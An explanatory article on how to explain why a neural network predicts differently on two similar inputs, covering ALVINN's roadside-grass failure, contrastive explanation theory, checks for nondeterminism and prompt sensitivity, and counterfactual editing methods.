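# Explaining why a neural network predicts one thing on one input and another on a similar input

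## What it takes to explain one prediction against another

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a prediction through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. An automatic procedure called training, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers in those steps by adjusting them over many examples until the outputs come close to the right answers. The network may then answer one question correctly and fail on another that looks almost the same, and its builders often cannot say why. Explaining such differences is part of interpretability, the study of how networks arrive at their outputs.

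In an early case from 1991, Dean Pomerleau, a robotics graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was training a neural network to steer a Humvee. The network learned from camera images and his own steering, and after a few minutes of training it drove alone. Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (2016) reports that one day the vehicle came to a bridge and swerved, and Pomerleau avoided a crash only by grabbing the wheel. The network had been steering by the grass along the roadside, and the bridge had none. According to the magazine, he discovered this only after extensive tests of how the software responded to different images.

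Pomerleau's thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), gives more detail on what is evidently the same failure, or a very similar one. He had trained the network, part of a system called ALVINN, on two miles of a four-lane divided highway. It then drove for about four miles along the highway, until it reached a bridge with concrete barriers along the edge and swerved so sharply that the safety driver had to step in.

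### What the network computed

ALVINN was small enough to describe almost in full. Its input was a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels, or 960 numbers from −1 (darkest) to 1 (brightest). Every pixel fed into each of four intermediate units, called hidden units, and every hidden unit fed into each of 30 output units. Each output unit stood for a steering direction, ranging from sharp left to sharp right.

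Each connection has a weight, a number set by training. A unit multiplies each incoming value by the weight on its connection, adds up the products and a constant, and squeezes the sum into a limited range, which in ALVINN is −1 to 1. The result, called the unit's activation, is f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where x₁ to xₙ are the inputs, w₁ to wₙ are the weights, b is the constant and f does the squeezing. A bright pixel pushes the activation up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative. According to Waibel's lecture slides, *ALVINN*, the network has 3,994 weights: 961 for each hidden unit (one per pixel and one for the constant) and five for each output unit.

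Networks that sort inputs into categories work the same way, usually with many more layers, and end with one raw score, called a logit, for each possible answer. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, and the answer with the highest logit is normally the prediction. For example, an image classifier might give "crow" a logit of 4.1 and "magpie" a logit of 3.8. It then predicts "crow", with a logit margin of 0.3. If a change to the image lowers the "crow" logit by 0.2 and raises the "magpie" logit by 0.2, the margin becomes −0.1 and the prediction flips. Two similar inputs on which the same network gives different predictions form a contrast pair, labelled A and B. In the Humvee's case, A might be the camera frame at the bridge and B a frame from the open road shortly before it.

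All of these numbers are open to view, but they are harder to interpret than the code of an ordinary program. A programmer who wanted a car to follow the grass would write a line with a variable for the grass and a condition on it, and a colleague could find that line. ALVINN had no such line. Whatever it had learned about grass lay in the weights that ran from the upper corners of the image to all four hidden units, and those same weights took part in every other steering decision. Pierre Baldi, a machine-learning researcher, compared this to the brain in an interview with Scientific American. He said the first digit of a phone number is probably stored in a bunch of synapses somewhere near the other digits, with no well-defined place of its own. The difficulty grows with size, and large networks now have billions of weights, though some researchers argue that such networks may be directly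 readable if their activations are first broken into better units.

### Inspecting, probing and testing

Pomerleau also looked at the network's weights, so the magazine's "only after testing" is slightly too simple. He drew a picture of the weights for each hidden unit, with white squares for positive weights and black for negative. In the network that failed at the bridge, the large weights lay in the upper corners of the image, and the centre and bottom mattered little. This was because grass ran along the left side of the training road for the whole two miles, and no guardrail or passing car ever hid it. In the small image, the grass formed a dark triangle in the upper left corner. The triangle grew as the vehicle drifted left, so its size was a good guide to how far to turn right.

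Inspection means looking at a network's numbers as they stand and interpreting them. It gave Pomerleau a good lead here, but it worked less well elsewhere in the thesis. One hidden unit looked like a detector for the left edge of the road, but it also had large weights down the far right of the image, which he could not reconcile with that interpretation. He concluded that pictures of the weights give only a rough explanation of what a unit does. More worryingly, a network trained without any left turns suppressed the correct steering direction on roads that required one, even though the picture of its weights showed nothing obviously wrong.

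Probing tests what information the activations carry. The researcher presents many inputs whose properties are known and checks whether the activations vary with the property of interest. In an early version, Pomerleau fed ALVINN roads at many positions and angles and recorded how each hidden unit responded. Researchers today usually train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether or how the output depends on it. For example, one of ALVINN's hidden units was active for a wide range of roads, which told Pomerleau very little about its function. When he multiplied its activation by the weight to the correct steering direction, the unit looked harmful, because it lowered the output for that direction on almost every road. When he repeated the calculation for a wrong direction, 15 places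 along the row of outputs, it became clear that the unit's function was to suppress wrong answers.

Testing an explanation means changing the input, an activation or the training and seeing whether the output changes. Pomerleau changed the input and the training. His test set held 180 highway images, 32 of which contained a guardrail, and the average steering error on those 32 was more than double the error on the whole set. He then trained a second network on the same road images, but in three out of every four presentations he altered the image by adding a patch of uniform brightness or recolouring an existing one, most often towards the upper corners. The new network's weights from those corners were small, and its error on guardrail images was no longer significantly different from its overall error. It crossed the bridge where the first network had swerved, and its best run was 21.2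 miles.

This evidence is much stronger because Pomerleau also tried adding random speckle to the whole image, a common way of making networks more robust, and those networks did worse than the original. The speckle hid the thin lane markings but left the big patch of grass visible, so the networks relied even more on the grass, which was misleading them. The improvement therefore came from making the corners of the image unreliable, not from adding noise in general.

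Pomerleau called the cause "grass", but ALVINN had no variable for grass. It had weights on dark and bright pixels in a corner. The thesis reports that when other vehicles passed, the first network often swerved towards or away from them depending on how bright they were against the background, which suggests that brightness was what mattered. Grass and brightness explain the accident equally well, but they lead to different predictions about the next one. If brightness was the cause, a dark hedge would have worked as well as grass, and a pale verge could have sent the car off course with no bridge in sight.

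### The form of the question

Pomerleau wanted to know why the network steered one way at the bridge and another way on the road before it. *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) brings together much of the philosophical work on such questions and turns it into formal definitions for artificial intelligence. Philosophers commonly start from the idea that people seldom ask simply "Why P?" They ask "Why P rather than Q?", where P is what happened and Q is what they expected, even if they leave Q unsaid.

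Miller gives the example of a program that correctly labels a picture of a crow. An explanation of why the program used the label "crow" might list the beak, feathers, wings, feet and colour. Most of that list is useless for explaining why it used "crow" instead of "magpie", because a magpie has a beak and feathers too. The useful explanation cites what differs, such as the magpie's white markings. The philosopher of science Peter Lipton made this into a rule, the Difference Condition. As Miller reports it, an explanation of why P happened rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of the case where Q did not happen.

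Explaining why a network predicted P rather than Q seems to require less than explaining in full why it predicted P and why it did not predict Q. Miller attributes the opposite view to Temple, who held that "Why P rather than Q?" only means "Why P and not Q?", which a full account of both halves would answer. Lipton replied that this demands far more than the questioner wants, or than anyone may be able to supply. Miller illustrates the reply with a toy classifier that names arthropods from five features: the number of legs, eyes and wings, whether the eyes are compound, and whether there is a stinger. Someone who knows only that a picture shows four wings can explain why the classifier answered "bee" rather than "fly", because a fly has two wings in this scheme. That person still can't say why it answered "bee", since the answer also depends on the other four features. The smaller requirement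 helps anyone who studies networks, because a complete list of causes would include every weight.

The question can still be about one input or two, and the difference matters for contrast pairs. "Why crow rather than magpie?" concerns one picture, with magpie as a hypothetical alternative. "Why crow here but magpie there?" concerns two pictures that were both given to the classifier. Van Bouwel and Weber, whose scheme Miller adopts, call the first a contrast of properties and the second a contrast of objects, where one object has property P while another has property Q. (They also allow for a contrast over time, in which the same object has P at one moment and Q at another.) Miller calls the one-input form the alternative question and the two-input form the congruent question.

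It is easy to confuse why a network gave an input one label rather than another with why it gave two similar inputs different labels. Suppose a network is given two photographs of the same crow, taken a second apart, and labels the first "crow" and the second "magpie". "Because the bird is black all over" is a fair answer to why the first photograph was labelled "crow" rather than "magpie". But the bird is black all over in the second photograph too, so something else must explain the different labels, perhaps a patch of glare on a wing. Many explanation tools address the prediction on only one input, and running such a tool on each photograph does not automatically explain why the predictions differ.

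The two-input question has the compensating advantage that both cases occurred, so nobody has to imagine what a magpie-like version of the picture would have been. Miller's definition for it is therefore simpler. A list of pairs of values explains "P on A but Q on B" if, in each pair, A's value is part of a cause of P, B's value of the same variable is part of a cause of Q, and the two values differ. The list must also include every such difference. For a bee picture and a fly picture, the explanation lists the stinger and the number of wings. It omits the legs and both facts about the eyes because they are the same in both pictures.

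### A test that runs in both directions

A definition of this sort specifies what would count as an answer but does not supply one. Miller assumes that the explainer already knows the causal structure, including variables such as legs and wings. In a trained network, the variables are pixels or words and a great many activations, and most of the work is finding the right ones. The researcher needs a way to check a suspected cause.

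Germund Hesslow's account of explanation provides the basis for one. His example, again as Miller reports it, is a barn that burned down after somebody dropped a lit cigarette in the hay. Oxygen was also necessary for the fire, but no one would offer it as the explanation. Hesslow compares the barn with a reference class, here the barns that did not burn, and sets two conditions. The other barns would have burned if the cause had been present in them, and this barn would not have burned if the cause had been absent. The cigarette meets both conditions, but oxygen meets only the second, because the other barns also had oxygen and did not burn.

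If input A takes the place of the burned barn and input B takes the place of the others, the conditions become two experiments. Removing the suspected cause from A should change A's prediction, and adding it to B should give B the prediction that A had. For the bridge, the suspected cause is a bright patch where dark grass used to be. Darkening that corner of the bridge frame should correct the steering, and brightening it in the open-road frame should cause the steering error. Pomerleau's thesis contains something close to the second experiment, a highway frame much like a typical one except for a guardrail on the left, on which the network's steering was far off. Because these were two similar frames rather than one frame and an edited copy, other small differences might have contributed. He did make exact edits of the kind the test needs, including one that changed only the grass, from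 very dark to very light, but he made them to train the second network.

Miller proves a related result for his own definition, that exchanging all the contrastive causes between the two inputs at once swaps the two predictions. This guarantee is limited, because exchanging everything that differs between A and B turns A into B, so the prediction for A becomes the prediction for B. A helpful explanation names a small part of the difference that is still enough to change the prediction, and with small parts the test can give mixed results.

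One reason a genuine cause can fail half the test is that a prediction may need several causes together. Miller's toy classifier labels any combination of features outside its table "unknown". Removing the bee's stinger stops the classifier from answering "bee", as expected if the stinger is a cause. But adding a stinger to the fly produces "unknown" rather than "bee", because a bee also needs four wings.

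Back-up causes produce the opposite pattern. Miller extends the toy example with a checker that compares the classifier's output with a human's label and reports a failure only if both are animal names and they differ. A picture of a spider with seven legs and no label passes, since the classifier outputs "unknown" and the label is missing. Restoring the eighth leg alone doesn't change the result, because there is still no label to contradict. Adding the label "bee" alone doesn't change it either, because the classifier still outputs "unknown". The picture fails only if both changes are made. A researcher who removed one cause at a time would conclude that neither the missing leg nor the missing label mattered, even though adding either one to a picture that fails is enough to make it pass.

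| How the suspected cause works | Removed from A | Added to B |
|---|---|---|
| It makes the difference alone | A's prediction changes | B gets A's prediction |
| It needs a partner that B lacks | A's prediction changes | B does not get A's prediction |
| A has a back-up for it | A's prediction stays | B gets A's prediction |
| Both inputs already have it, like oxygen | A's prediction changes | Nothing to add |
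| It has no influence | A's prediction stays | B's prediction stays |

So if the hypothesis fails in one direction, we should look for a partner or a back-up before dropping it. We should also run both directions every time. With removal alone, oxygen would pass as the explanation of the fire, and with addition alone, we would miss that A has a second route to the same output.

### Where the answer may lie

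Causes that pass the test can occur at several points between the training data and the output, and they can be compatible. The grass at the roadside, the large weights on the corners of the image and the two miles of road without a guardrail are all part of one explanation of the swerve, though they are useful for different purposes.

If people know which part of the input changed the prediction, they can anticipate where else the network might fail. Once Pomerleau knew about the grass, he could expect errors near guardrails, other bridges and passing cars, and a safety driver could keep a hand near the wheel in those places. Repairing the network takes more than this knowledge.

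If an explanation identifies an internal component, such as a hidden unit or a group of weights, one can try to repair the network by weakening or removing that component and checking what else gets worse. Pomerleau considered a similar design, which would limit the network's connections so that it had to ignore irrelevant features. The difficulty he saw was that nobody could say before training exactly where in the image the misleading features would appear.

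If the cause lies in the training data, the remedy is to change the data, which is easier when we know exactly what is wrong with them. Training ALVINN on more of the same road would probably not have fixed its errors at bridges. Pomerleau points out that bridges are rare even over many miles of highway, so a network can keep its total error low by following the grass nearly everywhere and making a large error at the occasional bridge. The patches of artificial brightness worked because they broke the link between the corner of the image and the correct steering far more often than real roads do.

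The last kind of answer, which was not available in 1991, comes from asking a language model (a network that produces text) to explain its own predictions. Such an explanation takes little effort to get, is in plain words, and may suggest a cause that the researcher had not considered. But it is also an output of the network under investigation, and it may give a sensible reason that had no part in the prediction. It is therefore a hypothesis like any other, which the researcher can test by removing the cause it names from A, adding that cause to B, and checking how the predictions change.

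## Checking that the two predictions really differ

Removing a suspected cause from A, or adding it to B, is informative only if the prediction would have stayed the same without the edit. A language model may answer the same question differently an hour later, and anyone who edited the question in between will attribute the change to the edit. The first step is therefore to run A and B unedited, under fixed conditions, and check whether their predictions still differ.

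### Fixing the conditions

The conditions include the exact version of the model, every setting and the whole prompt (all the text that goes into the model, including any hidden instructions added by an application). If the model runs on a company's servers, the date belongs in the record too. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a test in which several commercial models judged 68 applications under an invented statute with nested exceptions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 right in March and 67 in April, with the same prompt and test program. A researcher who tried in April to explain one of its seven March failures would probably have found that the model now judged that application correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 62 to 60, which may be ordinary variation between runs. The paper promotes a rule engine as a more dependable alternative, and unstable scores help that argument.

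Language models write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how random each choice is. At temperature zero, the program always picks the token with the highest logit. This is the best setting for comparing A with B, but not every model offers it. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 family has no temperature setting, according to *Confidently Wrong*.

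### Reading the margin

We should record the logit margin for each input as well as the answer, because the answer alone doesn't show how close the decision was. When there are only two possible answers, the probability of the first is 1/(1 + e^−m), where the margin m is its logit minus the other's. If the margin is +0.2 on A and −0.2 on B, the first answer has a probability of about 0.55 on A and 0.45 on B, and shifting the margin by slightly more than 0.2 toward the other answer will flip either prediction. Margins of +4 and −4 give the same two answers, but the probabilities are about 0.98 and 0.02, and a difference of 8 between the margins calls for a substantive cause.

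Other possible answers don't affect the calculation, because the ratio of two probabilities depends only on their two logits. If "crow" has a probability of 0.6, "magpie" has 0.2 and other birds share the rest, the margin of "crow" over "magpie" is the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.2, or about 1.1. The margin can therefore be calculated for commercial models that report probabilities but not logits. When the output is a long text, the margin to record is the one at the first token where the two outputs differ, because every later token continues a different text.

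When a service reports neither logits nor probabilities, we have to run each input many times at a temperature above zero and count the answers. A hundred runs estimate a probability near 0.55 with a typical error of about five percentage points, which is hardly enough to tell it from 0.45, but a handful of runs will tell 0.98 from 0.02. Counting is also the better method for models that write out their reasoning before they answer, because the margin at the final answer depends on that reasoning, which may change from run to run.

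### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, September 2025) reports an experiment that sent a large open model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The first 102 tokens were the same in all 1,000 replies. The next token began Feynman's birthplace, which 992 replies gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

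The variation comes from rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Each logit is the result of many long sums. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and its software splits up the sums differently depending on the batch size. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so other people's requests can change the last digits of a logit.

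Thinking Machines ran the same multiplication on the same data 1,000 times and got exactly the same result each time. This showed that the unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish, a common explanation for the differences, is not the main cause. When the company replaced the relevant operations with versions that add in a fixed order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. The fix slowed the server down, and in a speed test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42.

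Rounding can only flip a prediction that was already close. If it moves each logit by at most ε, the leading logit can fall by ε while another rises by ε, so rounding can't flip a prediction with a margin above 2ε. Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, start from this bound to build a system that rechecks only close decisions. On five open models, they found that changing the batch size altered between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens, counting only up to the point where the two texts first differed.

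Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how far the margin moves between runs of the same text. They ran each text through a small language model twice alone and then in a batch of 32. Running it alone a second time never changed a prediction. In float16, a 16-bit number format, batching changed 62 of 32,640 predictions, and the margin had been below 0.05 in every case. In bfloat16, a coarser 16-bit format common in deployed models, batching moved the margin by up to 0.375 (leaving out the most extreme 0.1% of cases). In 32-bit numbers, the margin moved by less than 0.0001 and no prediction changed. For this model, then, a margin of 0.2 would be safe from batch effects in float16 but well within the noise in bfloat16.

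The noise can also depend on input length, so it is worth measuring separately for A and B. In one setting, the same researchers found that no margins moved on texts of 512 tokens, but about half moved on texts of 384 tokens in batches of 8 or 16.

Repeating a deterministic run under the same conditions adds no evidence, because the result has to be the same every time. It can't show whether the prediction would hold up on a busier server. Repetition becomes informative when we vary something that ought not to matter, such as the batch size or the machine. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports tests across 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. Outputs at temperature zero varied between combinations, but using 32-bit numbers brought the variation in the leading token's probability close to zero.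 Anyone who can run the model on their own machine can therefore remove most of this noise by using 32-bit numbers, which takes roughly twice the memory and computing.

### Trying harmless variants

Rerunning a prompt tests whether the computation repeats. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that changing the wording or the order of the answers instead tests whether the result is robust. For a contrast pair, we can write perhaps ten variants of each input that should not affect the answer. These might add a line break, swap a word for a synonym or reorder the options in a text, or shift a photograph by one pixel or brighten it slightly. We should make each change to both A and B, so that they still differ only in the original way. If A's margins then run from 2.9 to 4.6 and B's from −4.4 to −3.1, the contrast holds. If A's run from −0.6 to 0.9, its original label depended on incidental wording.

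Such accidents used to have very large effects. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) found that formatting alone could change the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model of the time, by up to 76 percentage points. Large effects still occur. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports shifts of 30 points from changing only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt.

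But many of these swings come from the scoring. *Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) tested four open models from 2023 and 2024 on the same questions in five formats. The average gap between a model's best and worst format was 2.4 points for Qwen-2.5-72B and 76.3 points for Phi-4. One format asked for the answer in JSON, a strict notation for data, with no extra formatting marks. Phi-4 usually added them anyway, so the scoring program could read only 2.8% of its answers and counted the rest as wrong. Before explaining why a model got A right and B wrong, we should read both raw outputs, because the output for B may contain the right answer in a form the program rejected.

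Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, came to a similar conclusion after testing seven models with 12 prompt templates. When a language model judged the meaning of each answer, average accuracy barely changed between templates. They take this as evidence that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of rigid scoring. That seems right for averages, but contrast pairs are about single questions. In the same paper, human annotators checked the answers to a sample of questions under all 12 templates, and the answers were consistently right or consistently wrong for only 73% of the questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, this fell to 52%.

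This can happen less often with stronger models. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test in three prompt styles. The accuracy of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, both from 2025, stayed within two points across the styles. GPT-5 made about 12 errors with the plainest prompt and about 15 with each of the others, so changing from the plainest prompt to either of the others can have switched at most about 27 questions between right and wrong. Two small models scored around 60%, and Ku could not establish the same stability for them. A model that does well on one test can still make errors that depend on format, such as the well-known error of judging 9.11 larger than 9.8, which a later section discusses.

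### Chance in training

A difference can pass all these checks and still depend partly on chance in training. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, and a number called the random seed determines both. Networks trained from different seeds often reach the same accuracy but make different predictions on particular inputs, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. For example, two networks that each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly may have as few as 20 correct answers in common.

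Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, measured how often predictions on medical images depend on the random seed. For each combination of dataset and network design, they trained 50 networks whose seeds changed only the starting weights of the last layer. In the main experiments, nearly all of these networks were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the best in their group. Yet the diagnosis depended on the seed for 1.2% of images in the most stable combination, which classified blood cells, and for 50% in the least stable, which classified breast ultrasounds. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in language models trained from ten seeds at each of five sizes, all small by current standards. Accuracy was mostly similar across seeds, but agreement on individual multiple-choice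 answers was only about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, explain why this happens. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on ordinary test data but have learned different things. The seed, rather than the data, determines which of these networks training produces. D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with failures that the data make almost inevitable. One network for diagnosing skin cancer relied heavily on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions, as would any network that made the best use of those images. Pomerleau's ALVINN could be an example of either kind of failure. Both the grass and the lane markings were good guides on the training road, and a network with different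 starting weights might have relied more on the markings.

If retraining is possible, we can test whether the contrast depends on the random seed. We train, say, 20 networks on the same data with different seeds, give each of them A and B, and count how many reproduce the contrast. If 19 do, the cause probably lies in the data or the design of the network. If only six do, the contrast is partly due to the seed this network was trained from. Even if all 20 do, the true failure rate could still be about one in seven, so detecting rare exceptions takes more runs. The result also depends on what the seed controls. Lockfisch and colleagues varied only the last layer, and varying the order of the examples as well might have produced more disagreement. Some of their images got the same wrong diagnosis from all 50 networks, which points to a shared cause.

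Nobody outside a large AI company can retrain that company's models, and even inside one, retraining would rarely be worth the expense. Without retraining, we can still find out which part of the input moves the margin and which internal components carry the effect, because those are facts about one fixed set of weights. But we can't tell whether the data made that mechanism likely, even when the margin is large, because a different seed could still have reversed the prediction. Comparing the model with others trained on similar data may give a hint, but such models usually differ in much more than the seed.

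### Noise, near tie or stable difference

Whether the two predictions really differ depends on how large the margins are compared with how much they change between reruns and between harmless variants. The figures in this table are invented for illustration.

| Margins on A and B | Movement between reruns | Movement between variants | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2 and −0.2 | up to 0.4 | not needed | Noise |
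| +0.2 and −0.2 | below 0.001 | up to 0.6 | Near tie |
| +4 and −4 | up to 0.4 | up to 1.2 | Stable difference |
| +0.2 and −4 | below 0.001 | up to 0.6 | Near tie on A, stable drop of about 4 |

If the verdict is noise, we should drop the pair or run it again with higher numerical precision. In a near tie, almost any small edit would have flipped the prediction, so it is more useful to ask why the margin is so small on both inputs. A stable difference is worth explaining. In the last row, the label on A is little better than a coin toss, but something in B lowers the margin by about 4, and we should look for the cause of that drop rather than the cause of A's label.

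## Changing the input until the prediction changes

When the predictions for A and B differ stably, the cause must lie in the difference between the two inputs, because the same weights process both. The most direct way to find it is to turn one input into the other a piece at a time and record the margin at each step. Researchers call each deliberate change a counterfactual edit.

### Transferring the differences

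We first list every difference between the two inputs. For text, we should compare tokens as well as words, because a doubled space or a curly quotation mark that a reader wouldn't notice can change how the tokenizer splits a sentence. Two photographs differ in almost every pixel, so we have to group the pixels into larger differences, such as the glare on the wing, the angle of the head and the branch in the background. If we put glare and head angle in one group, later experiments can't separate their effects.

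We then copy each difference from A into B and, separately, from B into A, and record the margin each time. Next we copy combinations of differences. An invented example shows why the combinations matter. A network sorts repair requests into "urgent" and "routine". It predicts "urgent" for request A, "The heating in the nursery failed last night", and "routine" for request B, "The heating in the garage failed last week". The first difference is the room and the second is the time. The margin is the logit of "urgent" minus the logit of "routine".

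| Differences taken from A | Room and time | Margin | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (this is B) | garage, last week | −1 | routine |
| First only | nursery, last week | −0.5 | routine |
| Second only | garage, last night | −0.2 | routine |
| Both (this is A) | nursery, last night | +2 | urgent |

Changing one difference at a time in B never changes the prediction, so someone who starts there may conclude that neither the room nor the time matters. In A, either change alone is enough to change the prediction, and someone who starts there may report either one as the whole cause.

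The sizes of the effects are just as misleading. The margins of A and B differ by 3. Adding the room to B raises the margin by 0.5 and adding the time raises it by 0.8, for a total of only 1.3. Removing the room from A lowers the margin by 2.2 and removing the time lowers it by 2.5, for a total of 4.7. The totals disagree because part of the effect appears only when both differences are present. To calculate that part, we take the margin with both, subtract the margins with one each, and add back the margin with neither: 2 − (−0.5) − (−0.2) + (−1) = 1.7. The total from B omits this 1.7, and the total from A counts it twice. A correct explanation is that the network predicts "urgent" because the failure was recent and in the nursery, and that neither fact alone would have been enough. How to divide the 1.7 between the two facts is a matter of convention. Shapley values, which the next section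 explains, split it equally.

The same calculation works for larger groups. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations*, add and subtract the outputs for every subset of a group to isolate the effect that requires the whole group. In their example, a language model completes a sentence about a falling apple with "gravity", and the words "red", "apple" and "falls" have a joint effect on that prediction. They rely on a theorem that adding up such effects reproduces the network's output for every masked version of the input. Any table of outputs can be written as such a sum, whatever the network does inside, so the exact match reveals little about the network. The more informative claim is that only a few of the effects are large.

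Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten differences have 1,024 combinations and twenty have more than a million. With many differences it is better to bisect. If there are 64, we copy 32 of them from A into B, and if the prediction flips, we continue with 16 of those, then eight, and so on. If one difference is enough to flip the prediction by itself, we find it after six rounds. If neither half flips the prediction but all 64 together do, the cause has parts in both halves, as in the table. We then keep one half in place while bisecting the other, and afterwards do the reverse. If each half flips the prediction alone, there are two separate ways to change B's prediction to A's, and we should bisect both halves. Finally, we remove the remaining differences one at a time to check that each is necessary. Software engineers use an automated version of this method, called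 delta debugging, to find the part of an input that crashes a program.

### Letting a program search

Bisecting needs a B that is close to A, and sometimes a researcher has only A. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, let a program look for the edit instead. It starts from an input x and looks for a nearby input x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

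λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the network's output for the edited input, y′ is the output we want, and d measures how far the edited input is from the original. The number λ sets how much reaching the target counts compared with staying close. The program keeps raising λ until the output is near enough to y′. The search uses the same methods as training but changes the input instead of the weights.

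The results depend heavily on the distance d. Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance test score and race. They looked for the smallest change that would give each student an average prediction. With the ordinary squared distance, the method produced a grade average of 8.4 for one student and −1.6 for another, although the five students' real averages lay between 2.4 and 3.7. That distance counts a point of grade average the same as a point on the test, where scores vary far more. They then divided each change by the variable's typical spread and added up absolute changes instead of squares, which favours changing few variables. With this distance, one student, for example, would have had an average prediction with a test score of 34 instead of 39.

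For two Black students, the edit raised the test score and changed the recorded race to white, so their predictions depended on race. The edits for the other three students did not change race, but Wachter and her co-authors warn that this is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because the nearest edit reveals only some of what a prediction depends on.

A search that starts from A alone can explain why A got its label rather than another, but the edit it finds may have nothing to do with B. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that only allows changes taken from B. It edits a layer partway through an image network, where the picture is represented as a grid of cells. For bird photographs the grid is 7 by 7, and each cell holds 512 activations. The program tries replacing each of A's 49 cells with each of B's 49, for 2,401 possible swaps.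 It keeps the swap that most raises the probability of B's label and repeats the process until the prediction flips.

Changing the prediction took an average of 2.67 swaps for handwritten digits and 7.4 for birds, or 5.3 when the two bird species had similar features. The swapped cells lay on the bird 97% of the time, so the network was mostly using the bird rather than the background. When the researchers replaced B with another photograph of the same species, the most important cell in A usually stayed the same (78% agreement), which suggests that the result does not depend on one picture. But the two cells in a swap showed the same body part only 20% of the time, and in one case the program replaced a bird's head with another bird's legs. In *Making Heads or Tails*, Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) require both cells to show the same part. They report swaps that are 27% more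 consistent in meaning and a search about ten times faster.

These swaps change activations, and each cell's activations depend on a wider area of the picture than the cell covers. Pasting the corresponding patch of B into the photograph of A is therefore a separate experiment, worth running before concluding that the beak made the difference.

For text, *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) trains a second language model as an editor. MiCE blanks out the words to which the prediction is most sensitive, and the editor fills the gaps with text that suits the other label. A binary search over the share of blanked words, from 0% to 55%, finds a small share that still flips the prediction. MiCE flipped every prediction on a sample of film reviews while changing about 17% of the words. On school reading-comprehension questions, it flipped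 91.5% and changed about 33%. Training the editor on randomly blanked words also led to a flip for every review, but the edits changed about 26% of the words, which suggests that flips are easy to get and are informative only when the edit is small.

One edit suggested that the classifier relied on numerical ratings. It had labeled a review positive that praised a film throughout and ended with "7/10". MiCE changed the score to "4/10" but left the praise in place, and the prediction became negative. Ross and her co-authors then looked at 902 reviews in which a small edit had been enough to change the prediction. The edits removed or inserted numerical ratings far more often than expected from how frequently ratings appeared in the reviews. Checking an odd edit against many inputs is good practice, though a more direct test would change only the rating in a fresh set of reviews and count how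 many predictions flip.

Other methods train a generator, a network that draws the edited input in one step. *Fast Real-time Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) describes one that takes a handwritten character and a target label, and marks which strokes to erase and which to add. More recent generators for photographs are often diffusion models, which build a picture by removing noise in stages, and for text a researcher can ask a large language model for a minimal rewrite. Their edits look much more natural. But a generator has also learned what the target usually looks like, so it may make changes that don't affect the prediction. If we ask it to turn a crow into a magpie, it may add white markings, a longer tail and a different background, and the classifier may have responded only to the background. We should therefore undo the parts of a generated edit one at a time, as we would with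 the differences between A and B.

### From one pair to a family of edits

An edit that flips one prediction explains, at best, only that prediction. Researchers make the same kind of edit to many inputs to find out whether the same difference affects other predictions.

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts to make small changes to examples from ten existing tests, usually so that the right answer changed. The experts did not choose the edits to defeat a particular model. For most tests, producing about 1,000 examples took roughly one person-week. Model accuracy on film reviews fell from 93.8% on the originals to 84.2% on the altered versions, while people scored about 94% on both. On DROP, a test of reasoning about numbers in a passage, the model's score fell from 79.9 to 54.2. Its consistency on DROP, the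 share of sets in which it got the original and all the altered versions right, was only 39%.

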